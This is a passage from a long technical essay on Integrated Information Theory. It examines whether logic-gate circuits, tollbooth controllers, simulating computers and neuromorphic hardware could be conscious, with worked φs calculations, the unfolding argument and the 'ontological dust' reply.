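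This makes the grid less alarming, but it means giving up IIT's claim that Φ is the quantity of consciousness. The part about change also applies only while every gate is off. Once an engineer switches on a gate in a grid of XOR gates, its neighbours respond, and then their neighbours respond. In any case, solving the engineering problem does not require building a system with an interesting experience.

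### Two controllers for one tollbooth

In *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, Hanson and Walker (2020) designed two controllers for an electronic tollbooth that lifts its barrier after every eighth quarter. Each controller has three memory cells, which a clock updates together. The cells have eight possible states, one for each count from zero to seven. The two designs assign states to counts differently, so their cells must affect one another in different ways.

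The one-way controller counts in ordinary binary, with the smallest digit first. Its first cell flips with every coin, the second flips only if the first is on, and the third flips only if both of the others are on. Later cells never affect earlier ones. For the other controller, Hanson and Walker assigned the states at random, and the result needs feedback. For example, when its second cell is on, that cell copies the first, while the first cell's next state depends on both of the others. A driver could not tell the two controllers apart, but Hanson and Walker used PyPhi to calculate that Φ is positive in all eight states of the controller with feedback. Φ is always zero in the one-way controller.

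These results come from IIT 3.0. The 2023 rules, which allow single units to be complexes, change the picture considerably when applied by hand.

| Coins counted | State with feedback | Complexes with feedback | State of one-way controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | First cell; second cell | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | First cell; second cell | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | First cell; second cell | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | First and third cells as a pair | 110 |
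| 4 | 111 | First and second cells as a pair; third cell | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | First and second cells as a pair | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | First and second cells as a pair | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | None | 111 |

Every pair in the table has a φs of 2 ibits, and each single cell has 1. In the one-way controller, each of the three cells is a complex by itself in every state, again with 1 ibit, because the cell's next state always depends on its present one.

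With feedback, the three cells never form a single complex, because their joint φs is zero in six states and 0.42 ibits in the other two, well below the pair's 2 ibits. After seven coins, the supposedly conscious controller contains no complex at the scale of cells, while the supposedly unconscious one contains three. Feedback among all the parts is therefore not enough to make them a single conscious system.

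Hanson and Walker's argument still holds after the change of version, because it requires only that IIT give different results for two controllers that do the same thing. IIT's proponents agree that this happens. Albantakis and colleagues present three circuits of their own that count eight coins and have different cause-effect structures.

### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Doerig and colleagues had already turned such cases into a general objection, the *unfolding argument*. For any system with feedback, there is in principle a system without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. One way to build it is to replace each loop with a chain of units that passes earlier states forward. This "unfolding" changes the wiring and is unrelated to Tononi's unfolding of a cause-effect structure.

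Scientists cannot observe someone else's experience, so they infer it from what the person says and does. If two systems behave identically, scientists must infer the same thing about both. IIT predicts that one is conscious and the other is not, so its prediction must contradict the inference for one of them. Hanson and Walker conclude that the theory is already false by this standard.

IIT's proponents could instead infer consciousness from the wiring. But IIT itself is the only reason to think that differences in wiring affect experience, so they would be using the theory to test its own predictions. Hanson and Walker argue that nothing could then show the theory to be false. They want a measure to give the same result for all systems that the chosen method of inference cannot distinguish. Group complexity meets this requirement. To calculate it, researchers rewrite every circuit in a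 one-way form and then count certain operations in it.

Hanson and Walker gave both controllers exactly three cells, which avoids the usual complaint that unfolded systems are much larger than the originals and so are poor stand-ins for anything in nature. They understate the difference between the controllers when they describe it as merely a reassignment of binary labels, because the reassignment requires different wires and gates. An engineer who holds the first cell fixed in each controller will see the other cells behave differently in the two. The dispute is over whether this physical difference matters to experience.

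IIT's proponents have never denied that two systems can behave alike but differ in consciousness. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* had already described such a case, a "zombie" network without feedback, so the unfolding argument did not surprise them. Albantakis rejects the assumption that third-person evidence is all there is. A healthy adult knows from their own case that their reports describe real experiences. If a one-way copy replaced their brain, this confirmation would be missing, and the copy's reports would be evidence only that it produces reports. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, reject the related assumption that science can and should account only for objective properties, though they value behaviour and brain activity as scientific tools.

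This reply succeeds against the claim that IIT is already false. No experimenter has unfolded a human brain, and the theory makes testable predictions about ordinary brains. For example, it predicts that changing the connections within a person's main complex should change their experience even if neural activity stays the same. Albantakis also cites simulations in which simple agents evolved higher integrated information in complex environments under biological constraints. If real evolution worked similarly, animals' behaviour would be a fair guide to their consciousness, even though a machine's behaviour may not be.

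The reply gives less support to the verdict on the tollbooth. Neither controller gives reports that anyone can confirm from the inside, and a rival theory that gave both controllers the same score could fit the human evidence equally well. An engineer who wanted to know which tollbooth was conscious would have to trust one theory or the other.

### A computer that simulates four gates

A general-purpose computer can imitate any small circuit, including a conscious one. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) examined whether the computer would also acquire the circuit's consciousness. They started with a system of four simple units, P, Q, R and S, and designed a basic computer to simulate it.

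The computer described in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) has 117 units. Four data registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S, while other registers hold the program, which encodes PQRS's transition table. A multiplexer uses the current state to look up the next one, and buffer units store that next state until a clock allows the data registers to change. The computer needs eight updates for each step of PQRS, but it goes through the same sequence of states as PQRS indefinitely.

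According to IIT, PQRS is one complex with a high Φ for its size, while the computer as a whole has a φs of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. A clock that no other part affects would by itself explain the zero. The computer is also easy to cut because it has bottlenecks, places where all influence between large groups of units passes through a few components.

The researchers then reprogrammed the computer to simulate WXYZ, a system whose units follow Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells. WXYZ has a very different cause-effect structure from PQRS, but the computer's own structures remained as small and stereotyped as before. Grouping the computer's components into larger units did not reproduce WXYZ's structure either. Because the same design can be scaled up to any size, the researchers conclude that a conventional computer could reproduce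 a person's behaviour, and perhaps simulate every neuron in their brain, without having their experience.

This conclusion is narrower than the claim that computers are unconscious. Under IIT, each of the 24 complexes is a very simple conscious entity, so building this computer creates 24 such entities, and running PQRS on it does not add a larger one.

Tononi and Koch defend the distinction in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015) by comparing a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. The comparison works only if consciousness is like mass. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on what a system does, so they believe that minds are more like calculators than stars, and a simulated calculator really does add. Albantakis doubts that more capable AI will settle the matter and thinks the answer will depend on which theory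 better explains human experience.

IIT's mathematics may be compatible with functionalism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sketches a version of the theory that would measure the integration of a system's abstract organisation, regardless of the hardware that runs it. The computer running PQRS would then have the same score as PQRS, and presumably the same experience.

In the abstract, both tollbooth controllers are a cycle of eight states, and a cycle has no parts to integrate until someone divides it into components. With zero coins fixed as 000, there are 5,040 ways to encode the other seven states in three cells. Some of these encodings give an integrated system and others do not. In Tononi's version of the theory, the reason to choose one encoding is that an engineer built those cells and wires, but a purely abstract version would need a different reason.

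### Hardware that might qualify

IIT does not require a conscious system to be alive. Albantakis and Tononi write that an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious in the same sense as people are if it met all the postulates and had a very similar causal structure. According to Cerullo's *The Problem with Phi* (2015), Tononi and Koch have said the same of a *neuromorphic* device, whose electronic parts are connected and behave like neurons. The device would have to contain those connections physically, not just simulate them on an ordinary processor.

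Marshall, Findlay and colleagues are more cautious about neuromorphic hardware. They think it is promising because many units work in parallel and affect one another directly, without the bottlenecks of a conventional computer. But they have not yet calculated whether such a machine would form one large complex, and the lack of bottlenecks makes the calculation much harder. They propose starting with a model of a neuromorphic computer while it simulates a simple target system. The computer might have almost no cause-effect structure, a rich one unrelated to the simulation, or one resembling the target's. They also mention quantum computers, in which entanglement might add a further kind of integration.

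Since the 2025 revision of intrinsic information, IIT's proponents have held that a system needs some indeterminism to define a range of alternative states for itself. Taken literally, this would disqualify any deterministic circuit, including the idealised three gates and both tollbooth controllers. An engineer building a conscious circuit would then need parts that behave slightly randomly. This may be easy to arrange, because real electronic parts always have some noise, but the resulting φs would depend on the amount of noise as well as the wiring.

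### Whether a physical circuit has a score at all

These verdicts all concern models whose units someone specified in advance. Barrett and colleagues argue that IIT's quantities are not well defined for real physical systems. IIT's search covers many descriptions of a system, each with its own units, states and time steps. For each description, the calculation needs the probability of the next state given only the present one, which many descriptions do not provide.

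Suppose someone describes the tollbooth controller only as "low", for zero to three coins, or "high", for four to seven. Whether the next coin moves it from low to high depends on how long it has been low, which this description leaves out. Processes whose future depends on their past as well as their present are called *non-Markovian*. Barrett and colleagues say that brains are non-Markovian under most descriptions that researchers use. If even one description in the search has this problem, there is no definite maximum.

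If we assume that every possible past is equally likely, the result for some systems, such as a random walk, does not settle on a stable value as the calculation includes more of the past. IIT also gives all possible states equal weight, which is impossible for a continuous quantity, such as a voltage, that has no strict upper and lower limits. Fundamental physics describes the world in terms of continuous fields, so Barrett and colleagues think IIT will need to be reformulated to fit it.

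They also point out that nobody has computed φs or Φ for a realistic model of any physical system. Measurements of patients' brains use stand-ins, such as the complexity of the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse. These can be clinically useful, but they don't approximate Φ, because there is no known limit on how much they might differ from it.

The objection affects positive verdicts more than negative ones. If influence among some gates runs only one way, the gates do not form a single complex at that scale, and an engineer can see this from the wiring diagram without calculating anything. A positive verdict requires the full search across scales, and nobody has done that search for even one real gate.

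## What the components of a conscious circuit must be like

Whoever draws a wiring diagram can treat each logic gate as a single unit. On a breadboard, though, the gates are chips full of transistors, and IIT restricts which groups of small parts may count as one unit of a conscious system. Since 2025, Tononi's group has also counted perfect reliability against a system. Both points are problems for the three gates that scored 0.42 as an idealised circuit.

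### How small parts become one unit

*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) starts from *micro units*, the smallest things that anyone can manipulate and observe. Several micro units can make up one *macro unit*, and one update of the macro unit may span several micro updates. The *intrinsic units* of a complex are whichever permitted units, micro or macro, give it the highest φs, and they can differ in size.

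To define a macro unit, a researcher has to choose its micro units, the number of updates it spans, and a mapping that sorts every possible sequence of the micro units' states into "on" or "off". Marshall and colleagues allow only these two states. A unit with three or more would need an internal mechanism to tell them apart, and that mechanism's causal power would count towards the larger system, where no cut could affect it. For two micro units and one update, there are 14 possible mappings.

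Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues found in *Can the macro beat the micro?* (2016) that grouping a system's parts can raise its integrated information, and Marshall and colleagues confirm this with the 2023 formulas. Their smallest example has two noisy AND gates, each of which takes its own state and its neighbour's as inputs. When both gates are on, each has a 0.95 probability of being on at the next update. That probability is 0.06 for a gate that is off while its neighbour is on, and 0.05 in all other cases. With both gates off, each gate alone has a φs of zero and the pair has a φs of 0.005.

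Now treat the pair as one unit that counts as on only when both gates are on. If it is off, it stays off with probability 0.997. If it is on, it turns off with probability 0.0975. The chance level of "off" is the average of these, about 0.547. On the cause side, the selectivity is 0.997 / (0.997 + 0.0975), or 0.911, which gives

$$\varphi_s=0.911\times\log_2\frac{0.997}{0.547}\approx 0.788$$

The two gates barely affect each other while they are off, but together they make a reliable one-bit memory. Grouping them raises φs from 0.005 to 0.788.

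### The rule against reducible units

If any group of parts could count as a unit, a researcher could pick unrelated parts, choose a convenient mapping and obtain a high φs for a system that is not integrated. An earlier version of the framework tested the whole system by cutting connections between micro units, often through a macro unit, and did not test macro units directly. Marshall and colleagues now consider those cuts inconsistent, because a system made of macro units should have no smaller parts from its own perspective.

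The current rule applies φs to the candidate unit itself. If *J* is the unit and *v*ᴶ is the present state of its constituents, then

$$\varphi_s(v^J)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varphi_s(v^J)>\varphi_s(v')$$

for every valid system *v*′ that can be formed inside *J*, at the same time step or a finer one. Marshall and colleagues call such a unit "maximally irreducible within". It does not have to score higher than larger systems or systems that partly overlap it, as a complex does. If it did, no complex could have macro units, because each unit would have to outscore the complex it belongs to.

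The rule is meant to prevent what Tononi and Boly call building "something out of nothing". Marshall and colleagues illustrate this with four units in a square, all off, where each unit connects strongly to its horizontal neighbour and weakly to itself. They ask whether two vertical neighbours could form a macro unit.

| Connection between vertical neighbours | φs of one unit alone | φs of the vertical pair | Can the pair be a unit? |
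|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0 | No |
| Raises the chance of turning on by 0.01 | Higher than the pair's | 0.005 | No |
| Raises the chance of turning on by 0.25 | Lower than the pair's | Higher than either unit's | Yes |

The middle case matters most for real hardware. The pair is irreducible, but so weakly that one member alone has more integrated information than the pair. The parts of a gate can therefore interact without making the gate a unit.

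The rule brings IIT's proponents close to their critics. In their proposal for assessing artificial consciousness, Marshall and colleagues explain that the rule stops anyone from building a system with intrinsic, irreducible and definite causal power out of components that lack those properties. The critics' paper, *Only consciousness truly exists?*, relies on a similar principle, that real things must be made of real components. But Marshall and colleagues apply their principle to units within the finished complex, while the critics apply theirs to the parts before assembly.

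### A gate made of transistors

A real gate has to pass this test, but the three gates in the idealised circuit are micro units, which qualify as units automatically because they have nothing inside them to test.

In CMOS, the most common technology for digital chips, an AND gate usually consists of a NAND stage with four transistors, followed by an inverter with two. The NAND stage's output is off only when both inputs are on, and the inverter reverses it. If we treat the transistors as the smallest units and assume that influence runs only forwards, from the NAND stage to the inverter, nothing in the inverter affects the NAND stage. A cut that blocks influence from the inverter to the NAND stage therefore changes nothing, so the φs of the six transistors is zero and the AND gate is not a permitted unit. An OR gate built from a NOR stage and an inverter is ruled out for the same reason.

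If the gates on the breadboard are not permitted units, the three-gate system is not a candidate for the search, and the diagram's φs of 0.42 does not apply to anything on the board. The board could still contain a complex. Each gate feeds the other two, so the transistors of all three gates together form loops, and some set of them might have a positive φs. But that set would have different units, a different score and possibly different borders from the three-gate system that Cea, Negro and Signorelli described.

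Treating influence as strictly one-way is also a simplification. Transistors in the same stage share wires, so the voltage between two of them depends on both. A gate's output also slightly affects its input through stray capacitance. Once these effects are included, the whole gate might have a small positive φs. It would still fail if a single stage, a single transistor or something smaller had a higher φs, as in the middle row of the table.

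No published calculation seems to show which of these is true of a real gate. None of the worked examples in *Intrinsic units* is a transistor circuit. Even with each transistor simplified to on or off, six transistors over one update allow 2⁶⁴ − 2 mappings, about 18 billion billion, and a researcher would first have to check every smaller system inside the gate. Transistors are also not micro units, so a full calculation would have to start at a much smaller scale. We can fairly conclude that a simple forward-only model of a gate fails, and that the verdict on an actual chip is unknown.

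### Memory cells and gates with feedback

The clocked version of the circuit, in which a flip-flop stores each gate's output, looks more promising. A memory cell commonly contains two inverters that drive each other, and this loop could be irreducible. But a gate and its memory cell do not form one unit if the gate drives the cell without the cell affecting the gate.

An engineer could instead propose the three memory cells as the units and treat the gates between them as background. Marshall and colleagues allow background components to carry effects from one unit to another over several updates, but their rules prevent the background from combining the effects of different units, because only the units themselves should do that. Each background component can belong to only one unit, and the calculation replaces the signals it receives from other units with noise.

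This rules out the three-gate design, because its XOR gate has to compare signals from two memory cells. If one signal becomes random, with 0 and 1 equally likely, the output does too, whatever the other signal is. The memory cell that the XOR gate feeds would therefore receive no information from the other two cells, and the three cells could not form one complex.

Feedback inside each component could solve the problem. In another example, Marshall and colleagues build a macro unit from four micro units, A, B, C and D. Unit C behaves roughly like an OR gate with A and B as its inputs. Unit D responds to the other three and weakly affects A and B in return. This feedback is enough to give the four units a φs of 0.030, higher than that of any smaller system among them. The researchers then connect the group to a mirror image of itself and define each group's state by its output unit over two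 updates. Each group more or less copies the other. As a system of two macro units, they have a φs of 1.118, while the highest value for any system of micro units is 0.135.

An OR-like component can pass the test if its output stage affects its input stage and no smaller part of it is more integrated. Ordinary chip makers have no reason to meet this design constraint, but doing so does not seem impossible.

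### Why a perfectly reliable system scores zero

The 2023 version of φs gives higher scores for certainty, so a unit that always copies its own previous state scores 1 ibit, the most a single unit can. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi argue that this is a mistake. An experimenter can switch the unit on or off and see that it stays that way. But left to itself, a unit that is on can only stay on, so it has no alternatives of its own and therefore makes no difference to itself.

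They therefore require two things of a system. It must make one particular next state more likely than chance, which they call *intrinsic specification* and measure with the 2023 formula for intrinsic information. It must also leave other next states possible, which they call *intrinsic differentiation*. For the effect side,

$$i_{\text{diff}}=-\log_2 p_e(s'_e\mid s)$$

where *s*′ₑ is the next state that the system specifies. If that state is certain, its probability is 1 and differentiation is zero. If it has a probability of one half, differentiation is 1 ibit. The cause side has a matching formula, which uses the probability that the specified earlier state came before the present one.

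Intrinsic information is the smallest of the four quantities, specification and differentiation for both cause and effect. The new φs is

$$\varphi_s=\min\{\varphi_c,\ \varphi_e,\ ii\}$$

where φ꜀ and φₑ are the losses at the weakest cut, as before, and *ii* is intrinsic information. A system therefore can't have more integrated information than differentiation, however much it would lose when cut.

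When the three gates are in state 100, the next state is certain to be 001, so effect differentiation is zero. Cause differentiation is 1 ibit, because the previous state is equally likely to have been 110 or 001. The smallest quantity determines the circuit's score, so the score falls from 0.42 to zero.

A system now scores highest when its next state is only partly predictable. Suppose a system of three units makes one next state likely and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other seven. Specification and differentiation are equal, at 1 ibit each, when the favoured state has a probability of one half. Under the 2023 formula, the same three units could have had 3 ibits of effect information if their next state were certain.

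The revision takes account of where a system's alternatives come from, which is reasonable, but it does so only for differentiation. Specification still compares the favoured state with a chance level, an average over every state an experimenter could impose, including states the system would never enter by itself. If a copying unit lacks alternatives because it would never switch off on its own, it is unclear why its behaviour after someone else switches it off should still count towards specification. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi do not seem to address this.

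### Three gates that make mistakes

No physical gate is perfectly reliable, so the zero applies only to the ideal circuit. Suppose each gate gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others. State 001 then follows 100 only if all three gates are right, which has a probability of (1 − ε)³. The published equations therefore give

$$\varphi_s\le -3\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

This limit is 0.46 ibits if each gate makes one error in ten updates, 0.043 ibits for one in a hundred, and about 4 billionths of an ibit for one in a billion.

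The actual score may be lower than the limit because noise also weakens the connections that hold the system together. Repeating the earlier cuts with noisy gates gives the loss at the weakest one in state 100:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^2\log_2\frac{4(1-\varepsilon)}{3-2\varepsilon}$$

When ε is zero, this is 0.415. As errors become more common, it shrinks and differentiation grows. The two are equal when each gate errs about 7% of the time, and at that error rate the trio reaches its highest possible score in this state, about 0.33 ibits.

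Noise can also change which gates make up the complex. Under the 2023 formulas, the complex in state 001 contained the OR and XOR gates but not the AND gate. The 2025 measure gives a different result.

| Errors per gate | Trio in state 100 | OR and XOR in state 001 | Trio in state 001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One in a billion | 0.0000000043 | 0.0000000029 | 0.0000000043 |
| One in a hundred | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.043 |
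| One in ten | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

In state 001, the trio now scores higher than the pair at every error rate in the table except zero. When gates are very reliable, the limit on φs is roughly proportional to the number of gates, and three gates supply more alternatives than two. In state 100, too, no other set of gates scores higher than the trio at these error rates. A slightly noisy circuit would therefore be a three-gate complex in both states it normally alternates between, instead of losing the AND gate at every other update.

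This makes the critics' example more stable, but its scores are tiny at realistic error rates. One error in a billion updates would be far too many for a commercial chip, because a processor with a billion gates, each updating a billion times a second, would make a billion errors every second.

IIT sets no minimum φs for consciousness, so a tiny positive value does not by itself rule the circuit out. But the circuit cannot be conscious if something inside one of its gates has a higher φs. A single noisy unit that keeps its state about three times in four can have a φs of 0.43, about a hundred million times that of the trio with one error in a billion. If anything inside a gate behaves even roughly like that unit, the reliable circuit is not conscious under IIT.

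The revision has less effect on systems that were already noisy. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* reanalyses a six-unit network from the 2023 paper. The network's reliability depends on one adjustable parameter, and differentiation starts to limit φs only when that parameter rises above about 2.8. At 4, the value used in the original example, the six units still form a single complex. Below about 0.8, the network splits into pairs because there is too much noise, and it would do so with or without the new requirement.

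### Other sources of alternatives

Gates that malfunction are one way to meet the 2025 measure's requirement for a conscious circuit, but not the only way. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi distinguish differentiation from randomness at the smallest scale, and they list several sources of alternatives at the level of macro units.

Some randomness at the micro scale may survive when small units are grouped. As a source of this randomness, they point to quantum mechanics, especially theories in which a quantum state collapses at random into one of several possible outcomes, though they accept that the interpretation of such theories is disputed.

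A macro state also usually covers many micro states. Suppose a unit counts as off in two micro states, one that always leads to on and one that always leads to off. Every micro transition is certain, but if we know only that the unit is off, it is equally likely to be on or off next. Under IIT, an experimenter sets a macro unit to "off" by trying every sequence of micro states that counts as off, with equal weight. The uncertainty about the unit's next state therefore comes from grouping the micro states.

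For a logic gate, this means that the error rate in normal use may not be the relevant one. Chip designers suppress alternatives by making a range of low voltages count as off and produce the same output. But IIT's mapping must also sort the in-between voltages into on or off, even though a working gate passes through them only briefly. If a calculation gives those states full weight, a gate that almost never produces an error in practice might have considerable differentiation. The amount depends on the mapping and the gate's physics, and Mayner, Marshall and Tononi do not calculate it for any electronic device.

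Changing conditions outside the system can also supply alternatives, but only over several updates, because the calculation for a single update holds everything outside the system in its current state. An external random number generator feeding the gates would therefore count as fixed at its current value and add no effect differentiation. To make the gates less predictable from one update to the next, the engineer would have to put the noise inside them.

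Having more alternatives at a larger scale does not guarantee a higher φs there. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi reanalyse the two noisy AND gates, whose score had risen from 0.005 to 0.788 when they were treated as one unit, and find that the advantage disappears. The mapping that made the pair a dependable memory also makes the combined unit stay off with a probability of 0.997, so its differentiation, and therefore its φs, is only about 0.004. The two gates taken separately still score 0.005. The combined unit scores higher only if each gate's basic chance of error is above about 0.096.

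Tononi's group treats the requirement as one engineers can meet. In their proposal on artificial consciousness, Marshall and colleagues plan to add controlled randomness to a model of a neuromorphic computer and to the system the computer simulates. They then plan to adjust the computer until the two behave alike at a larger scale.

### Better components and the engineering problem

The two conditions weaken the example of three ordinary gates on a breadboard. In a simple model, the gates do not qualify as units, and even if they did, they are so reliable that the circuit would have almost no integrated information. Building the circuit from standard chips probably would not create the being that Cea, Negro and Signorelli described.

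The argument in *Only consciousness truly exists?* needs a conscious system that an engineer can assemble from parts that did not truly exist beforehand, but those parts need not be standard chips. The engineer could design noisy gates with internal feedback, and the 2025 requirement has no bearing on what those gates were before assembly.

A defender can base a better reply on the rule against reducible units. Suppose a gate has a positive φs, higher than that of anything inside it. Before the gate is wired to anything, it barely interacts with its surroundings, so a larger system that includes it is unlikely to have a higher φs. The gate would then be a complex itself and, according to IIT, a very simple conscious being. An engineer who wired three such gates together would be combining things that already truly existed by the theory's own standard, so the second premise of the critics'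 argument would be false in this case.

But the rule applies to a unit in its present state and under its present conditions, so a component can fail the test before assembly and pass once it is connected. Suppose a component contains an OR gate and an XOR gate that feed each other and share an outside input. If the input is on, the OR gate stays on whatever the XOR gate does, so the component is reducible and scores zero. If the input is off and stays off, the two gates copy each other, and the component has a φs of 2 under the 2023 formulas. With slightly noisy gates, its score under the 2025 measure is lower but still positive. An engineer could store the component with its input on, and it would become a permitted unit only when connected to a larger circuit that holds the input off.

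A defender could reply that the component's own gates were real all along, or that their transistors were. Each reply moves the question down a level, and the rule doesn't settle it at the bottom level because micro units are exempt from the test. This exemption allows something that exists for itself to consist of units that do not, as in Marshall and colleagues' example of two noisy AND gates. Each gate is a micro unit with a φs of zero, and together they have a φs of 0.005. Under the 2023 formulas, the pair then qualifies as a macro unit and forms a complex with a φs of 0.788. Under the 2025 measure, the pair is a complex as it stands.

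## Did the parts already exist as smaller conscious entities?

One reply to the engineering problem leaves IIT's account of existence intact. A loose gate could consist of a great many tiny conscious beings even if it isn't one itself, so the engineer would start with things that already exist. Tononi and his collaborators call these tiny entities ontological dust. *Only consciousness truly exists?* anticipates this reply and gives minimally conscious atoms as an example.

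Tononi and Boly suggest that the unconscious parts of a person's body might consist of trillions of these entities. Barrett and colleagues describe the result as a tiling of space and time. At any moment, every piece of matter belongs to exactly one conscious entity. Nearly all of these entities are tiny, and their borders shift as matter moves.

If this is right, even the robot that wires gates from a sealed box has real materials, because the grains inside the gates exist for themselves, whether or not anyone observes them.

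But the tiling has no gaps only if everything left over has some integrated information, which does not follow from the mathematics. When the three idealised gates are in state 101, the search finds no complex. The critics' unit C, which was off and had no connection to itself, also scored zero. The dust reply therefore depends on the physical claim that nothing real is like unit C.

### From many beings to one

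If a circuit of gates becomes a complex, exclusion requires the grains that make up its units to stop being conscious entities of their own. Tononi and Boly say the same of the molecules and atoms that make up the neurons in a conscious person's complex.

Two memory cells are enough to show the exchange in numbers. Suppose each cell keeps its own state with a probability of 0.744 at each update. Under the 2025 measure, each is a conscious entity with a φs of 0.43. The engineer then swaps the wires, so that each cell copies the other instead of itself, and just as reliably. Neither cell now affects itself, so each scores zero alone. Together they form a complex with

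$$\varphi_s=2\times 0.744^2\times\log_2(2\times 0.744)\approx 0.63$$

One being has replaced two. Its φs is higher than either cell's was but lower than their total of 0.85, so φs is not conserved. However, its experience can have more structure than either cell's. According to Tononi and Boly, a single unit can have at most one distinction and one relation, while a pair can have up to three distinctions and seven relations.

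In this example, the rewiring ended the small beings by removing each cell's power over itself. A being can also end because a larger one has overtaken it, as in Mørch's split-brain example. For the reverse change, Tononi and Boly predict that gradually weakening the bridge between the hemispheres would at some point suddenly split a single consciousness into two, after only a minor change in the signals crossing the bridge.

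When the two cells become a pair, only their units merge. The cells' experiences do not survive inside the pair's experience, which has its own distinctions and relations. Two beings end and a new one begins, so "destruction" and "creation" are more accurate terms than "merger", as in Mørch's version of fusion, where a new consciousness replaces the smaller ones.

Rewiring cells is less dramatic than it may sound, because IIT's conscious entities don't last long anyway. Tononi and Boly describe an experience as a structure that exists here and now, over perhaps 30 milliseconds in a human brain, and is "constantly renewed". Even an undisturbed memory cell is a succession of such structures. When the engineer rewires two cells, two of these successions end and one begins.

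### Waking up as a kind of assembly

Something similar may happen in everyone's brain each night. In dreamless sleep, neurons that have just fired fall silent for tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Most inputs then lead to the same outcome, so integrated information collapses. Tononi and Boly write that the sleeper's consciousness disintegrates into ontological dust. On waking, one large entity forms again.

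The comparison with waking up supports the dust reply by making what the engineer does seem ordinary, since nobody thinks that a person who wakes up has come from nothing. But a sleeping brain keeps the connections and memories of the person who fell asleep, while the gates have never before formed a conscious being together.

Infancy may be a closer match. Tononi and Boly suggest that the connections within an infant's sensory cortex are at first too random to support much consciousness. As these connections mature into a lattice, the cortex may suddenly become able to support a far richer experience. In that case too, a large conscious entity would appear where there had been only small ones.

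### Whether a thing without parts can be integrated

The critics' main objection concerns the smallest grains. Tononi and Boly assume that the world has a finite number of units and a finest grain, so dust can't consist of ever finer dust. At the finest grain, there may be conscious entities of just one unit, which IIT calls *monads*. But φs measures what a system loses when it is cut into parts, so the system must have at least two. *Phi-monads are conceptually problematic and mathematically undefined in Integrated Information Theory 4.0* calls this the Plurality requirement and concludes that the equations for φs are undefined for monads, which have no parts.

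The 2023 formulas support this conclusion if we take them literally. A monad has only one part, so there are no connections to sever. The loss and the number of severed connections it is divided by are therefore both zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined.

Before 2025, IIT's proponents had nevertheless given single units a φs, such as 0.49 for unit F in the miniature universe of eight units. The critics also reported a φs of zero for unit C. One way to get such numbers is to cut a unit's connection to itself. If a memory cell keeps its state with probability *p*, noise on that connection makes its two possible next states equally likely, and the loss is *p* log₂(2*p*), which equals the cell's intrinsic information under the 2023 formula. The cut shows that the cell affects itself, but not that several things form a whole.

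*Intrinsic cause-effect power* settles the matter with an explicit rule, under which a monad's φs equals its intrinsic information:

$$\varphi_s(s)=ii(s)$$

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi reason that a single unit by definition cannot be reduced to parts, so all of its intrinsic information counts as integrated.

Cea and Signorelli had already rejected this move in *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body*. They argue that it replaces φs with a different quantity, and that intrinsic information is not enough for consciousness under IIT's own postulates. Integration is a separate requirement, and a monad can't be said to meet it if the test for integration can't be applied to a monad.

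The new rule is less arbitrary than this suggests. Under the 2025 measure, φs is the smaller of a system's intrinsic information and the information it loses at its weakest cut. If no cut is possible, only intrinsic information limits the score, so φs equals it. This matches the mathematical convention of treating the minimum of an empty list as infinite.

It is harder to say whether a monad satisfies the postulate of integration. The axiom requires only that an experience not be reducible to separate experiences, so an experience with a single component would qualify, and Barrett and colleagues note that IIT allows such experiences. But when people notice the unity of their own experience, they notice that many things, such as the left and right sides of a room, belong to one whole, and a monad has no parts to unify. IIT 3.0 excluded single elements because they lack parts, which is also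 why the current version includes them. Tononi's group can therefore make monads consistent with the theory, but little evidence from experience supports doing so.

### A memory cell that sometimes forgets

The memory cell is also the standard example of a monad under the 2025 measure. Intrinsic information now includes differentiation, which requires a system to have real alternatives, so the cell's φs is

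$$\varphi_s=\min\{\,p\log_2(2p),\ -\log_2 p\,\}$$

The first quantity is specification, which rises as the cell becomes more reliable. The second is differentiation, which falls.

| Chance of keeping its state | Specification | Differentiation | φs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.158 | 0.737 | 0.158 |
| 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 0.9 | 0.763 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| 0.99 | 0.976 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
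| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A cell that forgets about a quarter of the time has the highest score. A cell that never forgets does not exist for itself.

Reliable cells may score higher than the table suggests, because under IIT the time step is also chosen to maximize φs. A cell that keeps its state 99 times in 100 scores only 0.014 over one update. After 35 updates, it has about a 75% chance of being in its original state. Marshall and colleagues' rules for macro units seem to allow treating those 35 updates as one step and the cell's last state as its state for that step. Its φs is then about 0.42. By the same reasoning, an isolated cell that flips at random, with the same probability from either state, can score close to 0.43 at some time step, however rarely it flips.

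This makes it much easier for dust to exist, but it also makes it easier for a single grain inside a gate to outscore the three gates in state 100, which can reach only about 0.33 over a single update. If a grain does outscore them, the circuit does not exist as an entity under the theory.

A well-integrated brain or a suitable circuit could still score higher than its smallest parts, because larger systems can have more intrinsic information. When a system favours one next state and all the others are equally likely, the most it can have rises from about 0.43 ibits for one unit to 0.75 for two, and keeps rising with size.

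### Whether the rule on units shows that the parts existed

A gate that satisfies IIT's rule against reducible units on its own was probably a smaller conscious entity before assembly, because it is likely to be a complex already. Other components may satisfy the rule only once they are connected, so the rule does not imply that every part was conscious beforehand.

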